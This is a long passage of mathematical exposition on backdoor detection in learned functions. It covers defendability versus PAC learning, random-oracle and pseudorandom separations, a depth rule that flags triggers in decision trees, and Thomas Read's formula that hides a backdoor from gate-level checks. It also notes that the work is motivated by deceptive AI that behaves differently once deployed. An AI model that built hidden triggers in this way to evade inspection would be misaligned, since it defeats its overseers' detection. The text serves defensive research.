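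The limit also isn't too generous to the defender. With unlimited time, the vote wins with probability 1 − δ when ε is at most δ/(15d). Since d is at most the length of the descriptions, this bound is an inverse polynomial. Every class with polynomial-length descriptions would therefore meet the definition if detection time were unlimited, so such a class can fail only because detection takes too long.

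The time limit doesn't grow as ε shrinks. The voting detector used about 1/(5ε) samples for each vote, which would be more than 10²⁹ if ε were 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so a fast detector has to choose its sample size another way.

### A fast learner gives a fast detector

Every efficiently PAC learnable class is efficiently defendable (Corollary 5.2). Christiano and colleagues prove this by keeping the vote and replacing the slow predictor with a fast learner.

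The defender sets the learner's error and confidence parameters both to δ/12. With clean labels, the learner then outputs a hypothesis with error at most δ/12 on random inputs, except with probability at most δ/12. Each prediction is therefore wrong with probability at most δ/6. The learner needs m samples for this, where m is polynomial in n and 1/δ.

The defender takes r votes as before, learning a new hypothesis for each from m fresh samples labelled by the suspect function.

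The earlier analysis of the vote used only the predictor's error rate with clean labels and the fact that each sample has at most a 1/5 chance of contamination. That chance is at most mε, so the defender needs ε to be at most 1/(5m), which is the inverse polynomial that the definition requires.

The defender then loses with probability at most 2 × δ/6 on heads and at most 4 × δ/6 + exp(−r/200) on tails. These bounds average to δ/2 + exp(−r/200)/2. If r is the smallest whole number above 200 ln(1/δ), the exponential is less than δ, so this average is less than δ. Since m and r are polynomial in n and 1/δ, the detector is fast.

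### Learning a conjunction by elimination

Suppose the bank records 100 yes-or-no facts about each applicant, writing 1 for yes and 0 for no. It keeps a list of required facts, such as having a steady job, and approves an applicant who has a 1 for every fact on the list. This rule is a *monotone conjunction*, an AND of some of n variables. There are 2ⁿ monotone conjunctions, one for each possible list.

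The VC dimension of this class is n. Consider the n inputs that each contain a single 0. A conjunction returns 0 on the input whose 0 is in position i exactly when it includes variable i, so some conjunction produces any given labelling of these inputs. The class can't shatter more than n inputs because it has only 2ⁿ functions.

Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, describes a fast learner for conjunctions, the *elimination algorithm* from Valiant's 1984 paper. The version for monotone conjunctions starts with a list of all n variables. For each sampled input labelled 1, it removes every variable that is 0 in that input.

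For example, suppose there are four facts and the true rule is x₁ AND x₃. The input 1110 has the label 1, so the learner strikes out x₄. The input 1011 also has the label 1, so the learner strikes out x₂ and is left with the true rule. It ignores inputs with the label 0.

With clean labels, the learner never strikes out a required variable, because every approved applicant has a 1 for that variable. It can only err by leaving unnecessary variables on the list, which can make it refuse someone the original would approve.

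An unnecessary variable does little harm unless approved applicants with a 0 there make up at least a fraction α/n of all applicants. If they do, the chance that m samples miss all of them is at most exp(−αm/n). Summing over the n variables gives the standard result that (n/α)(ln n + ln(1/β)) samples are enough for error at most α with probability at least 1 − β.

For n = 100 and δ = 0.1, both parameters are 1/120, and the bound requires about 113,000 samples per vote. The defender needs 461 votes, or about 52 million labelled inputs. Processing them takes around five billion single-bit checks, which is little work for a modern computer. The defence tolerates ε up to about 1.8 × 10⁻⁶. The defender loses at most 3.3% of games when the coin lands heads and 16.6% when it lands tails, for an average just under 10%.

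### Smaller samples tolerate larger changes

The standard bound overestimates how many examples are needed. Servedio gives a more general bound. For any finite set H of hypotheses, a learner that always finds a member of H consistent with its sample needs only (ln|H| + ln(1/β))/α examples. When H is the set of 2¹⁰⁰ monotone conjunctions, this is about 8,900.

Elimination is an example of the *closure algorithm*, which picks the most restrictive function in the class that accepts every positive example. *PAC Learning with Improvements* (2025) cites results showing that this algorithm needs on the order of (d + log(1/β))/α samples, which is the best possible up to a constant factor.

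The detector can use even fewer, because it needs only a low average chance of error. As in the analysis of the one-inclusion predictor, we can draw m random inputs and hide the label of each in turn. Elimination gets a hidden label wrong only if that input is the only approved one with a 0 at some unnecessary variable. Each of the n variables can cause at most one such mistake, so the error rate is at most n/m.

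This is the same guarantee that the slow predictor gives, so the fast learner is no weaker on this class. Setting m to 6,000 makes the error rate δ/6, as the vote requires. The defender then draws 5,999 samples per vote and tolerates ε up to about 3.3 × 10⁻⁵, nearly 19 times the figure from the standard bound. A learner that needs fewer samples therefore saves time and also lets the defender withstand an attacker who changes more inputs, because a smaller sample is less likely to contain a changed input.

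Richer classes, by contrast, require more samples and reduce the ε that the defence can tolerate. Suppose the bank's list contains conditions such as "owns a home or has no debts", each an OR of at most k facts or their negations. Servedio explains that the learner can treat each condition as a new variable and run elimination on these variables. There are at most (2n)ᵏ conditions, or 40,000 for n = 100 and k = 2. By the same calculation as before, each vote needs about 2.4 million samples, and the defence tolerates ε only up to about 8 × 10⁻⁸.

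Corollary 5.2 also covers other classes for which Servedio describes fast learners, including decision lists (chains of "if this, answer that, otherwise go on" rules) and parity functions (which return 1 when an odd number of chosen bits are 1).

### One wrong label can spoil a vote

Elimination is fragile when the labels come from a tampered function. Suppose fact x₇ is on the bank's original list and the attacker removes it. The trigger is an applicant with a 0 for x₇ and a 1 for every other fact. The original function refuses this applicant, but the backdoored function approves them.

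If a sample contains no altered labels, the learner keeps x₇ and predicts a refusal for the trigger, which is a vote to reject. But if the sample includes just one applicant whom the backdoored function approves and the original would refuse, that applicant must have a 0 for fact 7, so the learner strikes out x₇. It never puts a variable back, so the other 113,000 or so labels can't correct the error. The hypothesis then approves the trigger, as the suspect does, and the vote is to accept.

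At ε = 1.8 × 10⁻⁶, this spoils on average at most about a fifth of the votes, or 92 of 461. The number typically varies by about 9. Every vote from an uncontaminated sample is right, so the defender loses only if at least 231 votes are spoiled, which practically never happens.

A learner that chooses its own inputs would do worse here. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) describes how to learn a monotone conjunction exactly with membership queries. The learner starts from the all-1s input, sets one bit at a time to 0, and sees whether the answer changes. With 100 such queries, the defender would reconstruct the suspect's list, including the attacker's change, so the comparison would find no difference. The proof of Corollary 5.2 relies on random examples because they are unlikely to show the learner what the attacker changed.

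### The attacker's best case

Whether the attacker can hide a change to a conjunction depends on the distribution of inputs. Suppose first that each of the 100 facts is an independent fair coin toss, and that the original rule requires all 100 to be 1. This rule refuses almost everyone. In a random trigger, about 50 of the facts are 1, and the attacker can always build a valid backdoor by requiring only those. The new rule approves the trigger, but it approves only about one applicant in 2⁵⁰.

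The defender detects this backdoor easily. Almost every sampled applicant is refused, so the learner removes nothing from its list and predicts a refusal in every vote. The suspect approves the trigger, which disagrees with those votes, so the defender rejects.

The attacker can do better by adapting the construction behind the lower bound in Theorem 4.1. Each of the n inputs with a single 0 has probability ε, and the input of all 1s has the remaining 1 − nε. The attacker tosses a coin for each variable to decide whether to put it on the original list. If the trigger has its single 0 in position i, the attacker adds variable i to the list if it is absent and removes it if it is present. Among inputs with nonzero probability, this changes the output only on the trigger, so the backdoor is valid.

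No detector can do better than chance on such an input, even after reading the suspect's whole list, because toggling one variable of a uniformly random list leaves it uniformly random.

The vote fails because, at ε = 1.8 × 10⁻⁶, a sample of 113,000 contains any particular one of these inputs only about 18% of the time. Most votes therefore keep variable i and predict 0. The defender rejects when the suspect returns 1 and accepts when it returns 0, so it is right half the time.

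But the attacker can rarely insert a backdoor, because every monotone conjunction returns 1 on the input of all 1s and a random trigger differs from that input with probability only nε. The defender's unavoidable losses are nε/2, or about 0.009% of games with these figures. Even an attacker who chose the trigger could not raise these losses under this distribution, because the defender could reject every input containing a 0 and lose only when an honest input contains one.

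### Random functions: defendable without learning

The converse of Corollary 5.2 is false, at least when all programs can look up entries in a *random oracle*, a shared table that holds the result of an independent coin toss for every string of bits. Christiano and colleagues used a random oracle in Theorem 5.3 to build a class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently PAC learnable.

The class has one function for each n-bit key K. To compute the function on an input x, a program appends x to K and looks up the resulting string in the table. This takes a single look-up, and the function's description is just the key.

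There are 2ⁿ such functions, as many as there are monotone conjunctions, so Servedio's bound applies as before. For n = 100, about 8,900 labelled inputs would be enough to learn any of them, given unlimited time. The difficulty is finding the right function. For a conjunction, elimination can use an approved applicant to strike out variables and get closer to the true list. The search for a random function can't be narrowed this way, because a key with one wrong bit gives a function unrelated to the right one.

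Christiano and colleagues count hypotheses to prove that the class is unlearnable. A learner that runs for T steps can output fewer than 2ᵀ different hypotheses. Any fixed hypothesis agrees with a random function on at least three quarters of all inputs with probability at most exp(−2ⁿ⁻³). Even if T is as large as 1.5ⁿ, there are so few hypotheses that any of them is very unlikely to agree that often.

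(This count treats the hypotheses as fixed before the coin tosses. A hypothesis that looks up the table itself could copy the function perfectly, but the learner would first have to find the key. With 2ⁿ keys to try and no way to narrow them down, no fast learner can expect to succeed.)

Defending the class takes no work, because the defender can accept every input. Suppose n = 20 and the distribution is uniform over the 1,048,576 inputs. Two random functions differ on about half of these inputs, give or take a few thousand. The class has about 550 billion pairs of functions, but the chance that even one pair differs on less than 49% of inputs is below 1 in 10⁷⁰. The attacker may change the function on only a small fraction ε of inputs, so no function in the class is a valid backdoor for any other, and the defender wins whenever the backdoor is invalid.

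### Distributions that depend on the table

The attacker can choose a less even distribution. Only inputs with probability at most ε can serve as triggers, since changing any other input would exceed the limit. If these rare inputs together have probability at most 2δ, a defender who accepts everything loses at most a fraction δ of games. If they have more, that probability is spread over many inputs, and two random functions will very probably differ on close to half of it. Christiano and colleagues show that the chance that a given pair differs only on inputs with total probability at most ε is at most exp(2 − δ/ε). When ε is small enough compared with δ/n, this bound is tiny even after multiplying by the number of pairs.

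In their calculation, the distribution is fixed before the coin tosses, but an attacker could choose it after seeing the table. For example, the attacker could pick two functions and a distribution uniform over all the inputs where they agree, plus one input where they differ. Each function is then a valid backdoor for the other. But this works for only one trigger, and a random trigger will almost never be that one.

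A different counting argument works for every distribution. Suppose the attacker had a valid backdoor for every trigger in a set with total probability above 2δ, and we draw k triggers at random from this set. The function built for one trigger changes the output at any given other trigger with probability less than ε/(2δ). If ε is below 2δ/k², then for some choice of k triggers, none of the functions changes the output at another function's trigger.

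The attacker would then have k functions and k inputs, with each function differing from the original on its own input and on none of the others. For any particular choice of functions and inputs, this requires k² coin tosses to come out one specific way, which has probability 2^(−k²). There are at most 2^(n(2k + 1)) ways to choose the original, the k functions and the k inputs. With k = 3n, the chance that the table contains such a pattern is therefore at most 2^(n − 3n²), which is negligible. So whatever distribution the attacker picks, a defender that accepts everything wins with probability at least 1 − δ when ε is below 2δ/(9n²).

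Defence can be separated from learning without a random oracle. One can toss all the coins in advance and fix the results in a lookup table that belongs to the class. But the table has 2²ⁿ entries, which would take up about 137 gigabytes for n = 20 and be impossible to store for n = 100. The functions would then no longer be quick to evaluate, which any practical model has to be.

### Special cases that the defender can read

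Christiano and colleagues find this example unsatisfying because detection is trivial when the attacker has no valid backdoor. They therefore extend the class so that the attacker always has one.

Each function in the extended class follows one of the random functions everywhere except at a single input z, where it returns a chosen bit y. Its description lists the key K, the special input z and the bit y. With a uniform distribution, the attacker can insert a backdoor for any trigger x* by keeping the key, making x* the special input, and setting the bit to the opposite of the original function's output at x*. The new function differs from the original on at most two inputs, x* and the old special input.

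The defender looks at the description and rejects if the input in question is the special one. On tails, it is. On heads, a random input is special with probability only 1/2ⁿ. (If the attacker picks a distribution under which the special input is common, the defender can find this out from a modest sample and accept, since a valid backdoor can't change a common input.)

Relearning would not help here, because the extended class is no easier to learn than the original one. Black-box access would not be enough for a fast defender either, because the original function's answer on a random input and the backdoored function's answer on the trigger both look like fair coin tosses to anyone who can't find the key.

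Static detection also fails, even when the defender has the function's full description. Every function in the class has a special input, so having one is no sign of tampering. The attacker can choose the original's special input at random and set its bit to the opposite of the underlying random function's answer, so that the descriptions of the original and the backdoored function have the same distribution. The defender can detect the backdoor only by comparing the description with the input being evaluated, which runtime detection allows.

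For the extended class, then, reading the description achieves something that no fast learner can. But Christiano and colleagues still call the class somewhat contrived, and it does make the defender's job artificially easy, because the required form of description forces the attacker to write the trigger in a known place. An attacker who could write the same function as an arbitrary program would have no reason to leave the trigger where the defender could easily find it. The functions also still depend on a random oracle, which no real computer has.

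### Replacing the oracle with a pseudorandom function

Cryptographers' standard substitute for a random oracle is a *pseudorandom function*, a family of functions that have short keys and are quick to compute. Without the key, no fast algorithm that queries one of these functions can tell it from a truly random function. Such families exist if *one-way functions* exist, which are easy to compute but hard to invert on a random input. Most cryptographers believe that one-way functions exist, but nobody has proved it.

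Conjecture 5.4 is that, if one-way functions exist, some class of quickly computable functions is efficiently defendable but not efficiently PAC learnable. Christiano and colleagues expect that a pseudorandom function could replace the oracle in their example.

The part of the conjecture about learning follows from classical results. A fast learner that could predict a pseudorandom function on new inputs could distinguish it from a random one. *The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026) uses a strong form of this hardness result: if one-way functions exist, no fast algorithm can learn some classes of small circuits even slightly better than guessing. This holds even when the inputs are uniformly random and the learner may output a hypothesis from outside the class.

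The part about defence is harder, because two different keys could give very similar functions. Pseudorandomness is guaranteed only for a randomly chosen key and an observer with limited time, but the attacker in the game has unlimited time and can pick any two keys in the family.

We can easily build a pseudorandom function with this flaw by adding a random n-bit string a to the key of any pseudorandom function and flipping the output on the input a. A fast observer who doesn't know a will almost never query it, so the functions still look random. But two keys that differ only in a give functions that differ on just two inputs. An attacker can therefore always insert a valid backdoor under the uniform distribution by setting a to the trigger. Here the defender can read a from the key, but in another family, pairs of similar functions might be much harder to recognise.

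The count used for the random oracle suggests one way to avoid the problem. Accepting everything suffices as a defence for any family that never contains a large pattern of k functions and k inputs in which each function differs from the original only on its own input. Building a pseudorandom function for which k is always bounded by a polynomial in n would prove the conjecture.

Christiano and colleagues thought that adapting their proof might not be too hard, but as of early December 2026 nobody appears to have published a proof or refutation of the conjecture. Kaneko cited their work in October 2026 but studied backdoors that enter through training labels and did not address the conjecture. An adapted proof would still rely on functions built to look random, and Christiano and colleagues consider finding a natural class that is defendable but not learnable a central challenge.

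## Decision trees and Boolean formulas: detecting a trigger by inspecting the computation

For the special-cased random functions, reading the suspect function's description helped the defender only because it had to be written in a form that made the trigger easy to see. Decision trees are a more natural class in which white-box access helps.

A *decision tree* works like a flow chart. Each branching point tests one input bit, and each endpoint, called a *leaf*, holds the output 0 or 1. The bank's tree might first test whether an applicant has a steady job, and refuse anyone without one. It might then test for debts, approve applicants who have none, and approve those in debt only if they own a home. The *size* of a tree, usually written s, is its number of leaves, so this tree has size 4.

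Christiano and colleagues studied decision trees whose size is polynomial in n, under the *uniform* distribution, in which every input bit is an independent fair coin toss. They call a class *efficiently uniform-defendable* if a fast detector can defend it when the attacker has to use this distribution. Trees qualify both because a defender who holds the tree can relearn it quickly by making queries, and because the defender can detect the trigger without relearning anything.

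### Free membership queries

A defender with white-box access can run the suspect function on any input, and so can answer their own membership queries. This matters for decision trees because, under the uniform distribution, a known algorithm learns them in polynomial time using queries, while nobody has found one that uses only random samples.

The learner approximates the tree by a weighted sum of parity functions. Each weight is an estimate of the parity function's *correlation* with the tree, which is the fraction of inputs on which the two agree minus the fraction on which they disagree. As *Some Applications of Coding Theory in Computational Complexity* explains, an algorithm by Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin finds every parity function whose correlation with an unknown function exceeds a chosen threshold. The learner uses this algorithm to choose the parity functions, then answers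 according to the sign of the sum.

This works when a few parity functions account for nearly all of the unknown function, as they do for a small tree. A leaf at depth k contributes 2⁻ᵏ, up to sign, to the correlations with 2ᵏ parity functions, so it adds at most 1 to the sum of the correlations' absolute values. For a tree with s leaves, that sum is at most s. If the learner ignores every correlation smaller than α/s in absolute value, the squares of the ignored correlations sum to at most (α/s) × s = α. Apart from estimation errors, the learner is then wrong on at most a fraction α of inputs.

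To find the large correlations, the algorithm groups the parity functions by which of the first k bits they use. It estimates the sum of squared correlations in each group, discards groups where the sum is small, and splits the others by the next bit. Each estimate is an average over pairs of queries. The two inputs in a pair share all bits after the first k, but their first k bits are chosen independently at random. Two random samples would almost never match on so many bits, so the algorithm needs queries.

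The defender also has to avoid learning the attacker's changes. In the previous section, a learner that chose its own queries reconstructed a tampered conjunction exactly, including the change. The Goldreich–Levin queries are safer because each one is a uniformly random string by itself, although the two inputs in a pair depend on each other. Earlier answers affect which groups the algorithm keeps, but not how it draws its inputs. Each query therefore hits an altered input with probability at most ε, just as a random sample would, and q queries all miss the altered inputs with probability at least 1 − qε. When they all miss, the learner does exactly what it would have done with the original function.

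*Preserving Randomness for Adaptive Algorithms* (2016) gives a version of the algorithm in which q is about n log n times a polynomial in the inverse of the threshold. For trees of polynomial size, q is therefore polynomial, and qε stays below 1/5 if ε is less than 1/(5q), an inverse polynomial. The defender can then take a majority vote as in Corollary 5.2.

(Other query-based learners for trees draw their inputs with a few bits held fixed. Lange and Qiao (2025), in *Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning*, observe that these learners, too, use queries only to estimate averages over spread-out distributions. Fixing k bits multiplies the risk of hitting an altered input by at most 2ᵏ, so the same argument works with a smaller ε.)

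A polynomial running time can still be very long. For s = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, the vote requires α to be about 1/600, so the threshold is about 1.7 × 10⁻⁶. The simplest version of the algorithm estimates the squares of correlations this small, so it must measure an average to within about 3 × 10⁻¹², which takes about 10²³ queries per estimate.

The argument also depends on the distribution. Servedio describes query-based learners for trees that work under every distribution, but the defender can't safely use them, because ε limits the attacker only on inputs that D produces. If all the bank's applicants are adults, the attacker can change the classifier's decisions on children without increasing its error under D. A learner that queries an application from a child then gets the attacker's answer. In the agnostic setting, where no tree has to fit the labels, queries don't even make learning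 faster under arbitrary distributions. Goldwasser and colleagues cite a 2009 theorem of Vitaly Feldman's on this point as their reason for restricting their own defences to particular distributions.

### Learning trees from random samples is still slow

In 1989, Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and David Haussler published the classic learner for decision trees. It uses only random samples, which can come from any distribution. Its running time depends on the tree's *rank*, the depth of the largest complete binary tree that fits inside it. A tree with 1,000 leaves has rank at most 9, since a complete tree of depth 10 has 1,024 leaves. According to Servedio, finding a tree of rank r that fits m samples takes about m(n + 1)²ʳ steps. For n = 100 and r = 9, this is about 10³⁶ steps per sample.

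In general the time is n^O(log s), which grows faster than any polynomial when s grows with n. Assuming uniform inputs has not removed the logarithm from the exponent. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) gives an algorithm that learns from samples to within error α in time n^O(log(s/α)). That algorithm does more than the defender needs, because it tolerates labels that no tree fits and checks that its guarantee applies to the inputs it receives.

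The main obstacle is finding which bits matter. Suppose a function of 1,000 bits is the parity of ten of them. A tree with 1,024 leaves can compute it. A learner with queries can find the ten bits in about 1,000 queries by flipping one bit at a time and seeing which flips change the answer. A learner with only random samples might guess ten bits and measure how well their parity correlates with the labels. But the correlation is zero unless all ten are right, so getting nine right is no more informative than getting none right. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ sets of ten to try.

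A *statistical-query* learner uses samples only to estimate averages like this correlation. Lange and Qiao cite a proof that every such learner needs time n^Ω(log n) for trees of polynomial size under uniform inputs. Most known learning methods are of this kind. One exception is Gaussian elimination, which learns a parity function quickly by treating the samples as linear equations, but it doesn't work for an arbitrary function of ten unknown bits. Lange and Qiao add that no method that learns from samples can beat this bound if finding a sparse parity function in noisy data is hard. However, their setting is agnostic learning, so this doesn't settle the defender's case, in which some tree fits the clean labels exactly.

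When Christiano and colleagues wrote in 2024, no one knew whether a fast learner could succeed with uniform random samples alone, and the question still appears to be open.

### A valid backdoor puts the trigger at a deep leaf

Theorem 6.1 gives a defence that needs neither queries nor samples. The defender runs the suspect tree on the input and counts the bits the tree tests on the way to the leaf, ignoring repeated tests of the same bit because their answers are already fixed. This count is the *depth* of the leaf. The defender rejects the input if 2^(−depth) ≤ δ/s and accepts it otherwise.

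For s = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, δ/s is 10⁻⁵. This is between 2⁻¹⁷ (about 0.8 × 10⁻⁵) and 2⁻¹⁶ (about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵), so the defender rejects at depth 17 or more. Christiano and colleagues proved that this rule wins with probability at least 1 − δ whenever ε is below δ²/s², which is 10⁻¹⁰ here.

Suppose first that the coin lands heads, so the defender has the original tree and a random input. A fraction 2⁻ᵏ of uniform inputs reaches a given leaf at depth k, because k independent bits must each take a particular value. Each leaf that leads to a rejection is therefore reached by at most a fraction δ/s of inputs, and since there are at most s such leaves, the defender wrongly rejects at most a fraction δ. In the example, this is at most 1,000 × 2⁻¹⁷ of random inputs, or about 0.8%.

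Now suppose the coin lands tails. Consider all the inputs that reach the same leaf as the trigger x* in both the original tree f and the backdoored tree f*. On all of them, f outputs f(x*) and f* outputs the opposite answer, f*(x*). The trees therefore disagree on this whole set, so a valid backdoor requires the set to have probability at most ε.

An input belongs to the set if it matches x* on the bits that the two trees test along these paths. If the trigger's leaves have depth a in f and depth b in f*, there are at most a + b such bits, so the set has probability at least 2^(−a−b). A valid backdoor therefore needs 2^(−a−b) ≤ ε, so the trigger's two leaves can't both be shallow.

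The trigger's leaf in the original tree is usually shallow, because the attacker chose f before the referee drew x* at random. By the same count as for heads, 2⁻ᵃ is greater than δ/s with probability at least 1 − δ. When it is, dividing ε by 2⁻ᵃ gives 2⁻ᵇ < ε/(δ/s) < δ/s, so the defender rejects.

In the example, at least 99% of triggers reach a leaf of depth at most 16 in the original tree. Since 2⁻³³ is slightly more than 10⁻¹⁰, a + b must be at least 34, so these triggers reach leaves of depth at least 18 in the backdoored tree.

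Suppose the trigger's original leaf is at depth 10. The obvious attack is to replace that leaf with a chain of 24 more tests, so that only inputs matching the trigger on 34 bits get the new answer. This adds only 24 leaves, but it puts the trigger at depth 34. The attacker can't hide the change by rearranging the tree, because the proof makes no assumption about how f* resembles f. A shallow leaf with the wrong answer would affect too many inputs, whatever tests f* uses.

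The limit on size is also essential. A complete tree of depth 34 has about 17 billion leaves, all as deep as the trigger's leaf in this attack. In such a tree, depth would no longer distinguish the trigger from an ordinary input.

### Where the proof needs uniform inputs

The proof uses the uniform distribution twice, to set the probability of reaching a leaf at 2^(−depth) and to lower-bound the probability that an input reaches both of the trigger's leaves.

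The defender can adapt both steps to a *product distribution*, in which the bits are independent but each may have its own probability of being 1. The probability of reaching the leaf replaces 2^(−depth). Because the bits are independent, the probability of reaching both leaves is still at least the product of their probabilities. When the bits depend on one another, the second step can fail badly.

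For example, suppose the bank records 101 yes-or-no facts about each applicant and approves exactly those who have a guarantor. Half the applicants have no guarantor, and each of their other 100 facts is independently yes or no with equal probability. The other half have a guarantor, and exactly ten of their other 100 facts, chosen at random, are no.

If the trigger has a guarantor, the attacker builds a tree that first tests the trigger's ten "no" facts. It refuses the applicant if all ten answers are no, and otherwise decides by whether the applicant has a guarantor. This changes the verdict only for applicants who have a guarantor and exactly the same ten "no" facts, a fraction of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. But the trigger's leaf is only at depth ten, and about 1 in 2,000 applicants reach it. Nearly all of them have no guarantor, so the original tree would refuse them anyway.

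Both the depth rule and a rule based on the leaf's actual probability accept this trigger. Half of all triggers have a guarantor, so the defender loses half the games in which the coin lands tails, or a quarter of all games. A relearned reference would do better, because almost any sample fits the simple rule that the guarantor decides.

Christiano and colleagues suspect that similar methods would work for other classes of piecewise constant functions, perhaps even when inputs aren't uniformly distributed. The example shows that a defence for arbitrary distributions would need to look at more than the leaf the input reaches.

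### The cost compared with learning

The depth rule follows a single path through the tree and draws no samples. It therefore takes about as much computation as running the tree once, which anyone using the tree has to do anyway.

Every learner has to do more. Consider a complete tree of depth 9, whose 512 leaf values are set by independent coin tosses, and a learner that already knows every test in the tree. Each labelled input reveals one leaf's value, and the learner can only guess the rest. To reduce its error to 1%, it has to see about 98% of the leaves, which takes about 500 queries or 2,000 random samples. For δ = 0.01, the vote would then need 922 such learners, each with an even smaller error.

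Christiano and colleagues note that the comparison isn't quite direct, because their detector doesn't use the example oracle. But if drawing an example takes about as long as running the tree, their defence is much faster than any possible learner for this class.

The depth rule is faster than the vote of Theorem 4.1 but tolerates fewer changes. With 100 input bits, there are fewer than 2⁹⁶³⁷ trees with 1,000 leaves, so the VC dimension is below 9,637. The vote can therefore win 99% of games for ε up to about 7 × 10⁻⁸, nearly 700 times the limit that the proof gives for the depth rule.

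### Mechanistic defences

Christiano and colleagues call a defence *mechanistic* if it uses the way the function computes its answer on the given input. The depth rule is mechanistic because it never runs the tree on any other input and does not try to predict the original tree's answer. The vote uses the suspect function only as a source of labels.

Such defences might also suit the deceptive AI systems that motivated the research, where relearning could reproduce the deception. If such a system works out whether it is in training, some part of its computation must do so, and may be active on the trigger but inactive on most random inputs. A detector that recognised this part would not need to relearn the model. The Alignment Research Center has asked for more work on such methods, and there are few examples with proofs.

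*Boolean formulas* combine input bits using AND, OR and NOT gates, with each gate's output going to only one other gate. A formula has no leaves whose depth the defender could measure, but the defender can record which 0s and 1s each gate receives on the input in question and estimate how often that gate receives the same pattern on random inputs. If any gate receives a very rare pattern, the defender rejects the input.

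This works on a carelessly built backdoor. Suppose the original formula on 100 bits is x₁₀₀x₉₉, where writing two variables side by side means AND. The attacker adds a term that is true only when the first 99 bits are all 1, which gives x₁x₂…x₉₉ ∨ x₁₀₀x₉₉, where ∨ means OR. The two formulas differ only on the input with 99 ones followed by a zero. On that input the long AND outputs 1, which happens on a random input with probability 2⁻⁹⁹, so the defender easily detects the trigger.

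### Thomas Read's example

Thomas Read found a way to write the same function so that no gate receives a rare pattern. With four variables, the original is x₄x₃ and the backdoored formula is

((x₁ ∨ x₄x₂)x₂ ∨ x₄x₃)x₃.

Multiplying out the first bracket gives x₁x₂ ∨ x₄x₂. Multiplying out the rest gives x₁x₂x₃ ∨ x₄x₂x₃ ∨ x₄x₃. The middle term is redundant because x₄x₃ is true whenever x₄x₂x₃ is, so the formula simplifies to x₁x₂x₃ ∨ x₄x₃. This formula differs from the original only when the first three bits are 1 and the last is 0, so the trigger is 1110.

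The formula has six gates. On the trigger, they receive the following patterns.

| Gate | Pattern on 1110 | Inputs with the same pattern |
|---|---|---|
| x₄ AND x₂ | 0, 1 | 4 of 16 |
| x₁ OR the result | 1, 0 | 6 of 16 |
| that AND x₂ | 1, 1 | 6 of 16 |
| x₄ AND x₃ | 0, 1 | 4 of 16 |
| the two results joined by OR | 1, 0 | 4 of 16 |
| that AND x₃ | 1, 1 | 5 of 16 |

The trigger is one input in 16, but on that input every gate receives a pattern that at least a quarter of all inputs produce. With only four variables, no input is very rare, but the construction extends to any number n of variables. Each new stage takes the result g of the previous stage and computes (g ∨ xₙxₖ)xₖ, for k from 2 to n − 1. Christiano and colleagues note that every gate receives every possible pattern with probability at least 1/8, however large n is.

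When xₙ is 1, the stage outputs xₖ regardless of g, so on random inputs its output is equally likely to be 0 or 1. When xₙ is 0, it outputs 1 only if the first k bits are all 1. On random inputs, nearly every 1 that passes from stage to stage therefore comes from an input with xₙ = 1. On the trigger, the 1s come from the long run of ones, but a single gate receives the same values in both cases.

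For example, when the input is the trigger, the OR gate at stage k receives 1 from the previous stage and 0 from xₙxₖ. About one in eight random inputs produce the same pattern, usually because xₙ and xₖ₋₁ are 1 and xₖ is 0.

A defender can expose the backdoor by rewriting the formula. Multiplying out the brackets one stage at a time and dropping redundant terms reduces each stage to x₁x₂…xₖ ∨ xₙxₖ. The last stage contains the long AND, which outputs 1 on the trigger and on almost no other input. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a mechanistic defence for formulas might begin with this kind of rewriting.

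It is not clear which rewriting would work in general. Multiplying out (a₁ ∨ b₁)(a₂ ∨ b₂)…(a₅₀ ∨ b₅₀) produces 2⁵⁰ terms, so the defender can't expand every formula completely. An attacker who knows the rewriting rules can also look for a formula that those rules leave unchanged.

The defender could also check neighbouring gates together. In Read's formula, the gate xₙxₖ receives 0 and 1 on the trigger while the OR gate next to it receives 1 and 0. For both to happen, xₙ must be 0 and the first k bits must all be 1, which has probability 2^(−k−1). Checking pairs of gates would therefore detect this backdoor, but nobody has ruled out a backdoor that shows up only when larger groups of gates are checked together.

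Relearning also detects the trigger in Read's example, because the original function is a conjunction of two variables, which the elimination algorithm learns easily from random samples. The example is therefore an obstacle to one kind of inspection, but it doesn't show that formulas can't be defended.

### Are formulas defendable?

Polynomial-size formulas compute the same functions as polynomial-size circuits of *logarithmic depth*, in which every path from input to output passes through at most about log n gates. (In a circuit, unlike a formula, one gate's output can go to many others.) Christiano and colleagues ask in Question 7.1 whether this class is efficiently defendable, under reasonable assumptions about which problems are hard to compute.

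A fast learner would make the answer yes, by Corollary 5.2, but there is strong evidence that no such learner exists. The best one that Servedio reports takes time n^O(√s) for formulas with s leaves. Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant showed that a fast learner would also give a fast way to find *discrete cube roots*, a problem that cryptographers assume is hard.

Let N be the product of two large secret primes. Anyone can cube a number x and keep the remainder after division by N, but nobody knows a fast way to recover x from this remainder without the primes. Someone with the primes can compute a secret exponent that reverses the cubing. For example, if N = 33 and x = 5, then x³ = 125, which leaves remainder 26. The secret exponent is 7, and 26⁷ leaves remainder 5.

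A shallow circuit can do this calculation if its input already includes the remainders of 26, 26² and 26⁴, which are 26, 16 and 25. Since 7 = 1 + 2 + 4, the circuit only has to multiply these three numbers and take the remainder. For large N, the secret exponent determines which of the supplied powers to multiply, and a circuit of logarithmic depth can multiply the selected powers.

Anyone can make labelled samples by picking x at random and cubing it, so the samples don't make cube roots easier to find. A fast learner that could predict each bit of x from them could find cube roots without knowing the primes. If that is hard, no fast learner exists for this class.

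This evidence is only about learning. A defender has the suspect circuit and may be able to use its structure, as the depth rule does for trees. Question 7.1 is whether this advantage is enough to defend a class that no one can learn quickly.

Christiano and colleagues proved, under cryptographic assumptions, that no fast detector can defend the class of all polynomial-size circuits. Their proof doesn't settle the question for shallow circuits, because a function class can be easier to defend than a larger class that contains it. The attacker in the proof hides the change with an obfuscator, which guarantees that the resulting circuit has polynomial size but not logarithmic depth. In the game for shallow circuits, the attacker can only submit circuits of logarithmic depth.

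The Alignment Research Center mentions that the attacker might be able to replace the obfuscator with a *private puncturable* pseudorandom function. The owner of such a function can alter its key so that it no longer reveals the output on one chosen input, or which input was chosen. If this replacement works and shallow circuits can evaluate such a function, the answer to Question 7.1 would be no.

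### The search for a natural example

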